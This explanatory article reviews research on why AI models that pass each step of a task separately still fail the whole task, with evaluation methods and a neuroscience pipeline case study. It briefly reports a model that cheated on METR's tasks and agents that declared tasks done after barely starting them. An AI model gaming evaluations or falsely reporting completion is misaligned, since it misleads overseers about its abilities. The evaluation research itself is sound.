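# When AI models can do every step but fail the whole task

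## What it means to pass the steps and fail the whole

An AI model can often do every part of a job when given the parts one at a time, yet fail when given the whole job. The composition gap is how often the model gets every step of a problem right separately, minus how often it gets the whole problem right. Testers need to know about this gap because short, separate tasks are the easiest to write and mark, and a good score on them can lead people to conclude that the model could do the whole job.

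In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, build a share portfolio for a client whose mandate limited what it could hold. The nine stages ran from reading the mandate and researching companies to constructing the portfolio, checking it against the mandate and repairing any breach. The final portfolio kept to the mandate in all 33 runs when the researchers gave every stage correct input, but in none of 33 when each stage worked from the model's own earlier output.

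The failure began near the start, when the model wrote out the mandate in a plausible form that the next piece of software did not expect. The software silently dropped the limits it could not find, and the later checks compared the portfolio with this incomplete mandate and reported no problem. In both failing and successful runs, seven of the nine stages got full marks for handling the input they actually received. The tools also contributed to the failure, since the portfolio optimiser had no way to express two of the limits. The case is good evidence that such failures happen and of how they happen, but it covers only one model on one mandate, so it doesn't show how common they are.

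### The basic terms

Here, a model is a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and replies in text. Its context window is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words). An agent is a model that acts over many turns. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, traces most current agents back to one such loop of reasoning, action and observation, called ReAct.

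The scaffold is the software around the model that runs this loop and supplies the tools, memory and instructions. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In the main experiment by Bek and colleagues, ready-made procedures and tools raised the average score of eight models from 0.366 to 0.528 on the same financial tasks.

A step, or subtask, is a part of a job that a tester can give to a model and score separately. The whole task is the complete job, which the tester gives to the model all at once and scores on the final result.

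The time horizon measures how long a task an agent can manage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of all two-hour tasks. The tasks it completes reliably are much shorter, as the essay *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points out, and the human times come from engineers new to the code.

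### Three situations that look alike

When a model passes a test of each step but fails the whole task, there are three possible explanations. It may never have mastered one of the steps, and passed that test by guessing or because the test was easier than the step in the real task. It may be able to do every step, but not reliably. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten will probably pass a single test of any one step, but it will usually make a mistake somewhere in a task with ten steps. Or it may do every step reliably and still fail to put them together.

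If a model cannot tell whether the telephone or powered flight came first, it may lack one of the dates, or it may have both and fail to compare them. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for separating these two cases, using questions about dates. The researchers asked for each fact in several wordings and kept a question only if the model gave the right answer every time. They also asked each sub-question alone. They counted failures on the combined question only after these checks.

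All three situations occurred among the six small open models tested. Models without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the fact checks, so almost no questions passed the check and their failures had nothing to do with combining facts. For the other models, requiring stable answers removed 15 to 44% of the questions that would have passed if one correct answer per sub-question were enough. The remaining failures were real failures to combine facts. Three models gave stable answers on 88 to 90% of single facts but failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions. Those percentages are based on about twenty questions per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but missing facts can't easily explain such a wide spread.

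*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found a starker gap in a more artificial experiment. It used models of up to about 7 billion parameters and trained small blocks of input, each of which makes a model perform one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number or swapping neighbouring digits. With two blocks in the same call, average accuracy on the combined operation was at most 7.6%. When the models did the operations in two calls, with the first result fed into the second, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Leaving out the weaker skills did not remove the gap. The experiment tested learned blocks rather than agents, but it leaves little doubt that the models could do each operation separately.

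Real jobs tend to mix the three. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found some stages that no agent could do even in isolation, and others that agents did well in isolation but badly in the full pipeline. The investment desk is also closer to an unmastered step than it first appears, because the model's version of the mandate read well but was unusable in the next stage.

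Partial credit within a run also causes confusion. In *FACET* (2026), which generates practice tasks for command-line agents, runs satisfied 89% of the individual checks, but only 21% of completed runs satisfied all of them. Nobody had given the model those parts separately, so the difference may not be a composition gap. Most failed runs came close, but the figures don't identify which of the three situations caused the failure.

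### Where the idea comes from

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model has to identify John Boyne and then recall that he was born in 1971. The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two parts it answers correctly.

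*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on newer models and a wider set of tasks. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons at length before it answers. Increasing model size helped less. In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion.

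Part of the cause seems to be how models learn facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in extra training, but could combine an invented fact with an ordinary one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and examined its internal workings. Its lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate item (Boyne, in the example above), but its upper layers failed to apply the second fact to that item because training on single facts had only taught them to pass on an answer that was already there. Running the intermediate result through the same layers a second time largely fixed the problem.

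In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems with many steps rather than two: long multiplications, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three kinds of problem fell to near zero as the problems grew. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but still failed on larger ones.

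To find where the work went wrong, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and compared the model's written working with the correct graph. They called a wrong operation on correct inputs a local error, and a correct operation on wrong inputs a propagation error. Propagation errors were usually more common, meaning that the models could do the single operations but often did them on numbers that were already wrong. In one multiplication test, 82% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, which suggests that the model had partly memorised them.

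Dziri and colleagues also argued that the problem must grow with length. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and c the greatest chance that a step comes out right when its input is wrong. If s(n) is the chance of being right after n steps, then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s(n−1) + c,

and this upper limit falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε). In their problems c is a matter of luck and close to zero, so success heads towards zero as well. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, the same formula levels off at 90%. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and goes back has a way of raising c that a model doing sums unaided does not.

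The models in the 2022 and 2023 studies are now several generations old. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a set of tests from the start of 2026, asked newer models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Letting models write out their reasoning removes much of the difficulty. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it cut the remaining failures by a factor of three to five. Agents normally write down intermediate results, so the two-hop gap is unlikely to be the main reason they fail at long jobs.

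### What agents complete in late 2026

Agents now complete many long tasks from start to finish. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that few tasks in its collection are still too hard for the newest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by June METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. *FACET* lists a score of 78% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs.

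Models still struggle with longer or more entangled work. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined two to four ordinary desktop tasks into one session. When given the tasks one at a time, GPT-5.5, the best of four models, completed 63% of the individual tasks but only 31% of the full chains. When given them all in one prompt, it completed 15% of the chains. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), among runs that reached at least 80% of their local goals, 92% completed the whole task at the smallest workload and 66% at the largest.

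*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models so far, having Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra direct a simulated robot through hospital chores of five linked steps. Two of 15 runs passed all five steps. These first results do not establish a composition gap, because the researchers have not yet tested the steps on their own. The length of task at which agents fail has grown considerably since 2022, and these results do not show a limit to that growth.

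### Why the explanation matters

The simplest possible explanation is compounding error. Each step has a small chance of going wrong, so the chance of an error somewhere grows with the number of steps. Another is long context. A model may use its record of the job less well as that record grows, and may make more mistakes once the record contains its earlier ones. The model may also put in too little effort, stopping early or taking a shortcut when it could have finished. Or its orchestration may be poor, meaning that it does the pieces well but divides the job badly, loses track of what is left or fails to combine the results.

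Looking at failed runs does not establish why the agent failed. Siu and colleagues had a language model label 320 failed runs. In 60%, the agent had produced roughly the right file with a wrong value or format. In 15%, it had started several tasks and finished none, and in 8%, it had taken at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. An agent that quits after one action may be making little effort, or it may have lost track of the task in a long context.

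Some work also doesn't belong to any single step. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by an engineer who helped to create what became Google Docs, compares that project, which took about one person-year, with a later one that took about a hundred. On the larger project, engineers had to look over a month of faults, see a pattern and find one change that would remove the entire class. Work on one part also taught them things that changed their approach to the others, and an agent that handles one subtask and then loses its memory cannot pass such lessons on. This is one person's experience, but Jena and colleagues built a small version of the problem into a robot's task. A card visible only in the first picture shows which forceps to leave for the surgeon, and the robot's model needs that information one step later. In two of the six runs that reached the later step, the robot took the wrong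 forceps. Testing that step with the instruction restated would have missed the problem.

A tester's conclusion about the agent should depend on which explanation is right. If small errors compound, a modest gain in reliability per step can produce a large gain on the whole task, so today's failure is a poor guide to how the next model will do. If a long context causes the failure, a scaffold that keeps the record short may be enough to fix it. If the agent made little effort, it may already be able to do the job, and a report that it can't would be wrong. If the agent is weak at orchestration, it can do more under a human or software manager than it can alone.

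Misdiagnosing the failure also leads developers to fix the wrong thing. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a small web agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, that practised single actions until its success on them rose from 55% to 80%. Its success on whole tasks written by people rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%, because it often stopped before it reached the actions it had practised. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of security agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information from earlier in a task, but in most cases it had not got far enough to have that information.

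## Testing the steps and the whole on the same problems

Before asking why a model fails at a whole task, a tester has to show that it can do the steps. The most convincing way is to test the steps and the whole task on the same problems. The tester splits each problem into steps, gives the model each step alone with correct input, and gives it the whole problem in a separate session. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers may vary between runs. The tools, the limit on output length and the marking should stay the same throughout. The tester then works out the composition gap problem by problem.

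### Why average scores on the steps mislead

Suppose a model scores 90% on each of two steps. If its errors on the two steps are independent, it will get both right on 81% of problems. If the same problems are hard in both steps, the errors overlap and the figure can reach 90%. If the errors never overlap, it is 80%. A score of 81% on the whole task could therefore mean that the model loses nothing in combining the steps, or that it loses nine percentage points.

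The difference matters in real data. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a new set of two-step problems and on Bamboogle, an older set of two-step factual questions. The fourth column below multiplies the two average scores, and the fifth counts the problems on which the model got both steps right.

| Model and test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Averages multiplied | Both steps right | Whole right |
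|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Bamboogle | 63.2% | 45.6% | 28.8% | 42.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, Bamboogle | 72.8% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentCoMa | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 8B does eight points better on whole questions than its average scores on the steps predict, but nearly six points worse than its step results on each individual problem predict. The two comparisons probably differ because a question on an obscure subject tends to be obscure in both halves.

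A tester who has only the average score for each step can still work out the minimum share of problems on which a model got both steps right, by adding the two scores and subtracting 100%. In a preliminary run of AgentCoMa on closed models from OpenAI and Google, one model scored 94% and 98% on the steps and 67% on the whole task. It must have got both steps right on at least 92% of the problems, so the gap between that share and its score on the whole task was at least 25 points.

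Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that nothing goes wrong between steps. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to solve chains of linked problems, calls that assumption too optimistic and adds a separate term for keeping track of intermediate values.

### How many runs a step needs

Passing a step once is weak evidence that a model can do it reliably. Even ten passes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, because a model with that rate would pass ten in a row about one time in twenty. In Yu and colleagues' tests of historical dates, asking each sub-question only once would have overstated the failure rate on combined questions by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

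A generous pass rule can make a model seem worse at combining steps than it is. Researchers often count a step as solved if any one of several attempts is right. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 30% of the time and has no trouble combining them. For each step, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. But it gets the whole task right on only 9% of attempts, so it has a 47% chance of failing all eight. The tester would often find that the model can do both steps but not the whole task, when the only problem is that it does each step unreliably.

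The remedy is to work with success rates for each problem:

expected score on the whole = average over all problems of (success rate on step 1 × success rate on step 2)

For the model just described, this gives 9%, which matches its actual score. Because the formula multiplies within each problem, it also accounts for problems where both steps are hard.

### AgentCoMa: common sense and arithmetic together

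Experts wrote AgentCoMa's 260 problems by hand and set aside 180 of them for the test. Each problem requires one common-sense choice and then one arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and the model must say how many items go into a cabinet for electrical things. In the common-sense question, the model only has to say which items are electrical. In the arithmetic question, it is given the drill, the cords and the leaf blower and has to say how many items that makes.

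Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models and reported 16 of them in detail. On average, these 16 got both steps right on 80% of the problems and the whole task right on 51%, a gap of 29 points. The gap ranged from about 17 points to 38 across the models.

In about three quarters of the failures on whole problems, the model had solved both steps separately. The share was 58% for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 83% for larger ones, which seldom failed a step. These figures imply that models failed roughly 40% of the problems for which they had solved both steps. The 29-point gap understates these failures because it subtracts the roughly 6% of problems that models got right as a whole after failing a step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes the same two kinds of mismatch in two-part factual questions, with models failing up to 18% of cases after getting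 both parts right. A tester should report the size of both groups, since the difference between them doesn't show how large each one is.

Forty-five people with no special training answered the same questions without calculators. They got both steps right on 79% of the problems and the whole right on 83%. Different people answered the steps and the whole of any one problem, so this comparison is looser than the one for the models. Still, Llama 3.3 70B did better than these people on the steps, at 90%, and worse on the whole, at 73%.

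Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. Based on the published scores, the average gap was 27 points for ordinary assistant models, 28 for models trained on worked examples of reasoning, and 32 for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. But the researchers ran each question only once and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a reasoning model. On harder mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 ran out of tokens on 54% of its unaided attempts when the limit was 4,096. With a limit four times as high, it solved 143 of the problems instead of 85. AgentCoMa's problems are much easier, but some reasoning models may also have run out of tokens on them, so AgentCoMa's result is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

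The gap was small on other two-step problems, averaging about one point on Bamboogle and less than one on MultiArith, a set of two-step sums. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that mixing two kinds of reasoning causes the difficulty. To test whether the extra detail in the whole problem was responsible, they added the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense question. This lowered the average score on that step from 88% to 81%, which could account for perhaps a quarter of the gap. A fair test of a step should therefore include the same distracting detail as the whole problem.

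### Doing only one of the two steps

Alazraki and colleagues identified the neurons in two of the models that contributed most to each kind of question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the whole problem overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3% with those for the common-sense step. The other model showed a similar pattern. The models seem to have treated the whole problem as an arithmetic problem and neglected the common-sense choice that had to come first.

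Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, saw the same thing in models' answers. They gave 12 open models, most of them old, examples of two simple operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping two words. They also gave a few examples of the two operations combined, then asked the models to apply both to new words. More examples of the single operations made the models worse at the combination. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one operation, and extra examples of that operation made this more likely.

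Performance improved when the researchers rewrote each single-operation example as a combined example with the missing step marked. The models had apparently failed to recognise that the problem had two parts. A tester can therefore lower a model's score on the whole task by filling the prompt with examples of the individual steps.

### STaD: adding help piece by piece

AgentCoMa's scores show that models fail the whole task but not where they fail, which matters in longer problems. To find where a model fails, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, revealed the answers to the steps one at a time. In their example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Suppose a model gets her daily income wrong. The tester adds that she uses seven eggs a day and asks again. If the model fails again, the tester also adds that nine eggs are left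 to sell. If the model now answers $18, it can do the multiplication but not the subtraction and multiplication together.

A larger "teacher" model wrote the steps and their answers, and the researchers kept a problem only if the teacher could solve every version of it. For each problem a model had failed, they recorded the fewest revealed steps it needed to get the right answer. Some problems remained unsolved even when every step but the last was revealed.

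An and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The model can't do the individual steps reliably.
- It can do the steps but struggles when several of them have to work together.
- It seems competent at every step in isolation but fails to apply that knowledge within the actual problem.

The method reveals differences between models with the same overall score. Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 3.3 8B both got about 32% on a set of date and time problems. But on one common type of scheduling problem, Qwen failed 23% of the problems even with full help, while Granite failed 8%. The method also shows when help with one step isn't enough. Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly 22% of the time when given the overlaps in people's free periods, and 44% when also given the possible meeting slots.

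The list makes the three kinds look more distinct than they are. The six models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and they had modest scores on some skills that An and colleagues describe as relatively well mastered. For example, the models scored between 42% and 71% on arithmetic with lengths of time when it was tested alone, so many failures on problems that use it may be failures of that step. The researchers also counted a problem as recovered if the model solved any of its versions, so each added piece of help also gave the model another attempt.

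### When the step questions give away the plan

Splitting a problem into questions tells the model how to solve it. A model may therefore pass every step but fail the whole problem because it never worked out the steps itself. The tester would be wrong to call this weakness in planning a failure to combine results.

Giving a model the plan along with the whole problem tests whether the plan alone is enough to solve it. An and colleagues did this with three models by replacing the revealed answers with blanks, so the models saw the steps but not their results. The models then solved only about 12% of the problems they had solved with the answers filled in.

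Wang and colleagues ran a more thorough test on six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model mathematics problems with no help, then with a plan, then with the plan and the correct answers to its steps. They also tested each step alone, and allowed eight attempts at every problem and step. To check that any benefit came from the plan's content, they tried a generic plan and a plan for a different problem. One 8-billion-parameter model solved 96 of 354 problems with no help, 96 with the generic plan and 78 with the plan for a different problem. It solved 123 with the right plan and 140 with the right plan and the answers to its steps.

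So the leaked plan does help, and on some problems it helps a lot. Another 8-billion-parameter model was given 38 competition problems that it had failed in an initial screening, and it solved 17 with the right plan and five with a generic one. But a leaked plan can't explain every failure. On 33 to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, the model solved every tested step at least once but never solved the whole problem, even when given the plan and the answers to all those steps. A leaked plan also doesn't explain much of the gap in AgentCoMa, because the prompt for the whole problem already included two worked examples that showed the choice first and then the sum. Prompting the models to ask and answer their own follow-up questions still left a gap of 27 points.

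The 33 to 48% range doesn't measure how common such failures are in mathematics generally, because Wang and colleagues selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter model failed even though it solved their steps. Among 73 problems they chose from two public collections without testing the steps first, the model passed every step on only one. Removing problems that a language model flagged as marking errors lowers the range to 24 to 37%.

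On one problem, Qwen3 8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given a plan and both answers. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it from the same plan and answers in six of eight attempts. This is the best single piece of evidence that models sometimes fail to combine known results, but such failures may be fairly rare. When the researchers gave Qwen3 8B the plan and answers for 18 problems they had labelled as another model's real failures to combine steps, it solved 16 of them at least once. Combining working parts was also seldom the obstacle in a small trial with ten programming problems, where 6.5% of attempts succeeded unaided, 41% with a plan, and 89% with a plan and working pieces of code.

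### Who decides what counts as a step

Different people might split a problem into different steps. Wang and colleagues had a second teacher model write new plans for 53 of the problems. The new plan had the same effect on gpt-oss-20b as the original for 83% of them, and the plan with answers had the same effect for 87%. The full diagnosis was less stable, and the two plans led to the same label for only 22 of the 39 problems on which they compared it. With more steps, the model is more likely to fail one, which changes the label from a failure to combine steps to a missing step. In *STaD*, a second teacher identified on average 3.7 of the same five most common sticking points.

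Both methods also leave out the last step, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. The model often has to combine the earlier results in that step. "Every step" therefore means every step but the last, and some apparent failures to combine results may be failures at that untested step. Testers can reduce this doubt by deciding how to divide each problem into steps before they see any results, and by repeating the analysis with a different division.

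### Marking the steps and the whole differently

In AgentCoMa, GPT-4o marked the common-sense answers, while a program checked answers to the whole problem for an exact number. GPT-4o agreed with a human expert on 94% of 200 answers and was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, so the difference in marking can't explain a gap of 29 points.

Marking matters more in other studies. Yu and colleagues examined 251 apparent failures to combine facts and found that 28% came from scoring or formatting. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models that answer spoken questions. Prompting one of them, MiniCPM-o, to work step by step raised its mathematics score by 42 points when answers had to be inside special tags to count. When a language model extracted the answers instead, the prompting hardly changed the score, so most of the apparent gain came from following the format.

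Marking can also make the steps look harder than they are. The models in *STaD* solved 78 to 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but scored only 11 to 29% when tested separately on extracting the numbers from the text. They could hardly have solved so many problems without extracting the numbers, so the step questions were probably ambiguous or the marking too strict. When a model scores far better on a whole task than on a step the task requires, the tester should check the step test before drawing any conclusion about the model.

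### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have published results from running AgentCoMa or *STaD* on the leading models of late 2026. Alazraki and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for other researchers' results, but in October 2025 it still listed only their own from August. Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Today's best models would probably have little trouble with two-step problems about cabinets, so we shouldn't assume the gap in AgentCoMa is the same size for them.

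The closest recent evidence comes from ChainWorld, the test with linked desktop tasks. GPT-5.5's success on full chains was 16 percentage points lower when it received all the tasks in one prompt than when it received them one at a time. The tasks were the same, so this is a real gap, although the model did the separately prompted tasks in one session rather than in isolation. The difference between 63% success on single tasks and 31% on full chains doesn't establish a gap, because at 63% per task, independent errors alone would reduce success to 40% for chains of two tasks, 25% for three and 16% for four.

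## A worked case: a scientific pipeline tested stage by stage

Testers can also compare the steps with the whole on a much larger job, though the results are harder to interpret. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether coding agents could write software that turns raw videos of fruit flies into a statistical result. Some of the stages would take an expert days or months to build. The researchers set each stage as a separate task, then the whole pipeline as one task. They then fed correct data into the agents' finished pipelines to locate the errors.

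### From video to result

The experiments test whether disturbing particular neurons changes the way a fly walks. Scientists breed lines of flies in which light affects a small, known set of neurons, then film the flies with the light off and on. This study used ten such lines and a control group, with four videos of each and about ten flies per video. The pipeline has to measure how long each leg stays on the ground during walking, and decide whether the light changed that time more in each line than in the control flies. The work has seven stages:

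1. Body tracking: find every fly in the video and follow it without confusing it with its neighbours.
2. Registration: locate the edge of the round arena, convert pixels to millimetres and clean up gaps in the tracks.
3. Keypoint tracking: train a model on labelled images to find 21 points on a fly's body, including the tips of its legs.
4. Feature computation: calculate 16 measures of movement from written definitions.
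5. Walking classification: train a second model to recognise when a fly is walking.
6. Gait segmentation: decide for each leg, in each frame, whether it is on the ground.
7. Statistical comparison: test each line against the control flies, separately for slow and fast walking.

To pass a stage, an agent's code had to be good enough for a scientist in the field to use in place of their own. Where correct labels existed, the researchers scored both the agent's code and the scientists' established software against those labels. Body tracking had to be at least as accurate as Ctrax, a tracking program from 2009. The keypoint model's errors could be up to 1.5 times as large as those of the scientists' model, and the walking classifier had to reach 95% of the scientists' accuracy. For registration, feature computation and the final statistics, the agent's output had to match the scientists' output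 within a set tolerance, such as 5 pixels for the centre of the arena. The last stage required 60 correct decisions on statistical significance, one for each combination of ten lines, two walking speeds and three thresholds, with some leeway for borderline values.

Setting these standards took several rounds of correction. The researchers found flipped coordinates in the scientists' own registration data and errors in the feature definitions that peer reviewers had missed. They also had to state the target accuracy in the prompt, because agents tended to build poor keypoint models without it. Without these corrections, several stages would have looked harder for agents than they are.

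The main agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both models also attempted the separate stages in a third scaffold, Terminus-2. Each agent attempted every task three times. It developed its code on a small part of the data, and the researchers then ran the code on the full set. Agents had 6 hours for a single stage and 24 hours for the whole pipeline.

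### Results for each stage

The table shows how many attempts passed. The pipeline columns cover the runs in which the prompt described every stage.

| Stage | Alone, all four agents | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, in pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Registration | 8 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
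| Keypoint tracking | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Feature computation | 10 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3* | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3* |
| Walking classification | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gait segmentation | 2 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3* |
| Statistical comparison | 8 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

\* The researchers could score these only after replacing the agent's body tracking with correct tracks, because they had to match the agent's flies to the real ones.

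Agents often passed a stage alone and then failed the same stage in the pipeline. This is better evidence of a composition gap than the lack of a correct final result in any full run, which doesn't establish a gap by itself. No agent ever passed body tracking, so none could do every stage, and the pipeline would probably have failed even if the agents had combined the stages perfectly.

The scaffold also affected results on the separate stages. GPT-5.4 passed keypoint tracking on all three attempts in Codex and on none in Terminus-2. Results for two stages also depend on the tolerances set for passing. Doubling the tolerances would raise gait segmentation from 2 passes to 8, and halving them would cut feature computation from 10 passes to none. Most other pass/fail results would not change, and body tracking would fail either way.

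Body tracking was difficult partly because the agents had no labels or score to aim for, so they had to judge their own output. In six of eight attempts, the agent submitted a worse version than one it had already made, and in four the final version was worse than the first. In keypoint tracking, where the prompt gave a target error, every attempt with several versions improved on its first, and 9 of 11 ended with their best. Agents looked at images of their results but seldom drew the right conclusion. In one full run, a bug made the cropped pictures of flies visibly crooked. The agent looked at one, decided the wings were the cause, and soon went on to train its model.

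### Stages that got worse without bad input

Horstmann and colleagues largely ruled out the obvious explanation, bad input from an earlier stage, for failures in registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification. They scored these stages independently of the agent's earlier output. For example, they tested every keypoint model on the same kind of held-out images, whether the agent had built it as a separate task or as part of the pipeline.

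Keypoint tracking gives the clearest result. Claude Code and Codex passed it on all six attempts when it was tested alone, but on only one of six in the pipeline. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 1.5% of the time, and halving or doubling the tolerance doesn't change the counts.

The evidence from the other two stages is weaker. Registration fell from five passes in six attempts to one, but the average scores barely changed, so the code had become slightly less consistent. Walking classification fell from five passes to three, which could easily be chance. This stage was also not fully protected from earlier mistakes, because in the pipeline the agent trained its classifier on movement measures calculated by its own code, rather than the ones researchers supplied in the separate task.

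Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the models. In the pipeline runs, nearly half of the keypoint and walking model files broke the interface specified in the prompt, so the researchers could not evaluate them. Codex's published scores suggest that this affected it in both stages, because they are so widely spread that two of the three attempts at each stage must have scored about zero. The remaining walking classifier scored about 3.4, compared with a passing score of 1 and a Codex average of 1.2. The remaining keypoint model scored about 0.74, so it failed on quality.

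The pipeline task may have made such errors more likely. The prompt required each model's code to be in a file called model.py, and the test software loaded both files under that name. An agent working on one stage has only one such file, but the pipeline needs both in the same program, where the names can clash. An agent that renames one file to avoid the clash may save a model that the test software can't load. Handling this is part of the larger job but a different skill from training a good model. A tester who wants to know whether the model itself got worse should repair the file and score it.

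### Feeding correct data into the pipeline

In a correct-input test, the tester replaces the output of one or more earlier steps with output known to be correct, then runs the later steps unchanged to see whether they now succeed. The comparison in the investment example was a correct-input test.

Horstmann and colleagues ran two such tests on the code from the full runs, without letting the agents revise it. The final score is the share of the ten fly lines for which every significance decision was correct.

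| Input to the final stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own output from every earlier stage | 47% | 30% |
| The same, but starting from correct body tracking | 53% | 33% |
| Correct output from every earlier stage | 93% | 83% |
| The final stage set as a separate task | 100% | 73% |

The scores in the first row are worse than they look. Across all 12 full runs, the agents had 48 chances to identify a line with a real effect and did so once. The 48 chances imply that four of the ten lines had a real effect, so a script that always reported no effect would have scored 60%.

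Correct body tracking barely helped, and the final stage still failed in all six runs. The agents' own tracking may still have done harm, because the final stage also depends on the leg positions, the walking classifier and the gait segmentation, and a serious fault in any of these can spoil the result even when the tracking is correct.

With the correct tracks, the researchers could score feature computation and gait segmentation within the pipeline, and the agent did worse on both than in the separate tasks. But gait segmentation still relied on the agent's own keypoint model and walking classifier, so errors in those may have caused its lower score.

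When the agents were given correct output from every earlier stage, their final scores rose substantially, so most of the failure arose before the final stage. Codex did about as well with correct input as it had on the separate task, given how much its scores varied, so the earlier stages can explain its whole loss. Claude Code still scored slightly lower than it had on the separate task, and the researchers conclude that its final stage had weaknesses of its own. The evidence for that is thin, because the published averages imply that two of its runs got all ten lines right and the third got eight.

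Even a clear shortfall would have been ambiguous, because each agent wrote and tested its final script on faulty data from its own earlier stages. Supplying correct data afterwards can't undo choices the agent made to suit the faulty data. The two tests also don't identify which middle stage did the most damage. A tester could find out by correcting every stage except one, and repeating this for each stage.

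Correcting a single component works better when the tester already knows it caused the failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) used this method on agents that follow verbal directions through a space. The researchers first identified the component responsible for each failure, then replaced its output with the expected one. This repaired 81% to 97% of failures, depending on the component. The rates were lower for perception, memory and planning than for the decisions that depend on them.

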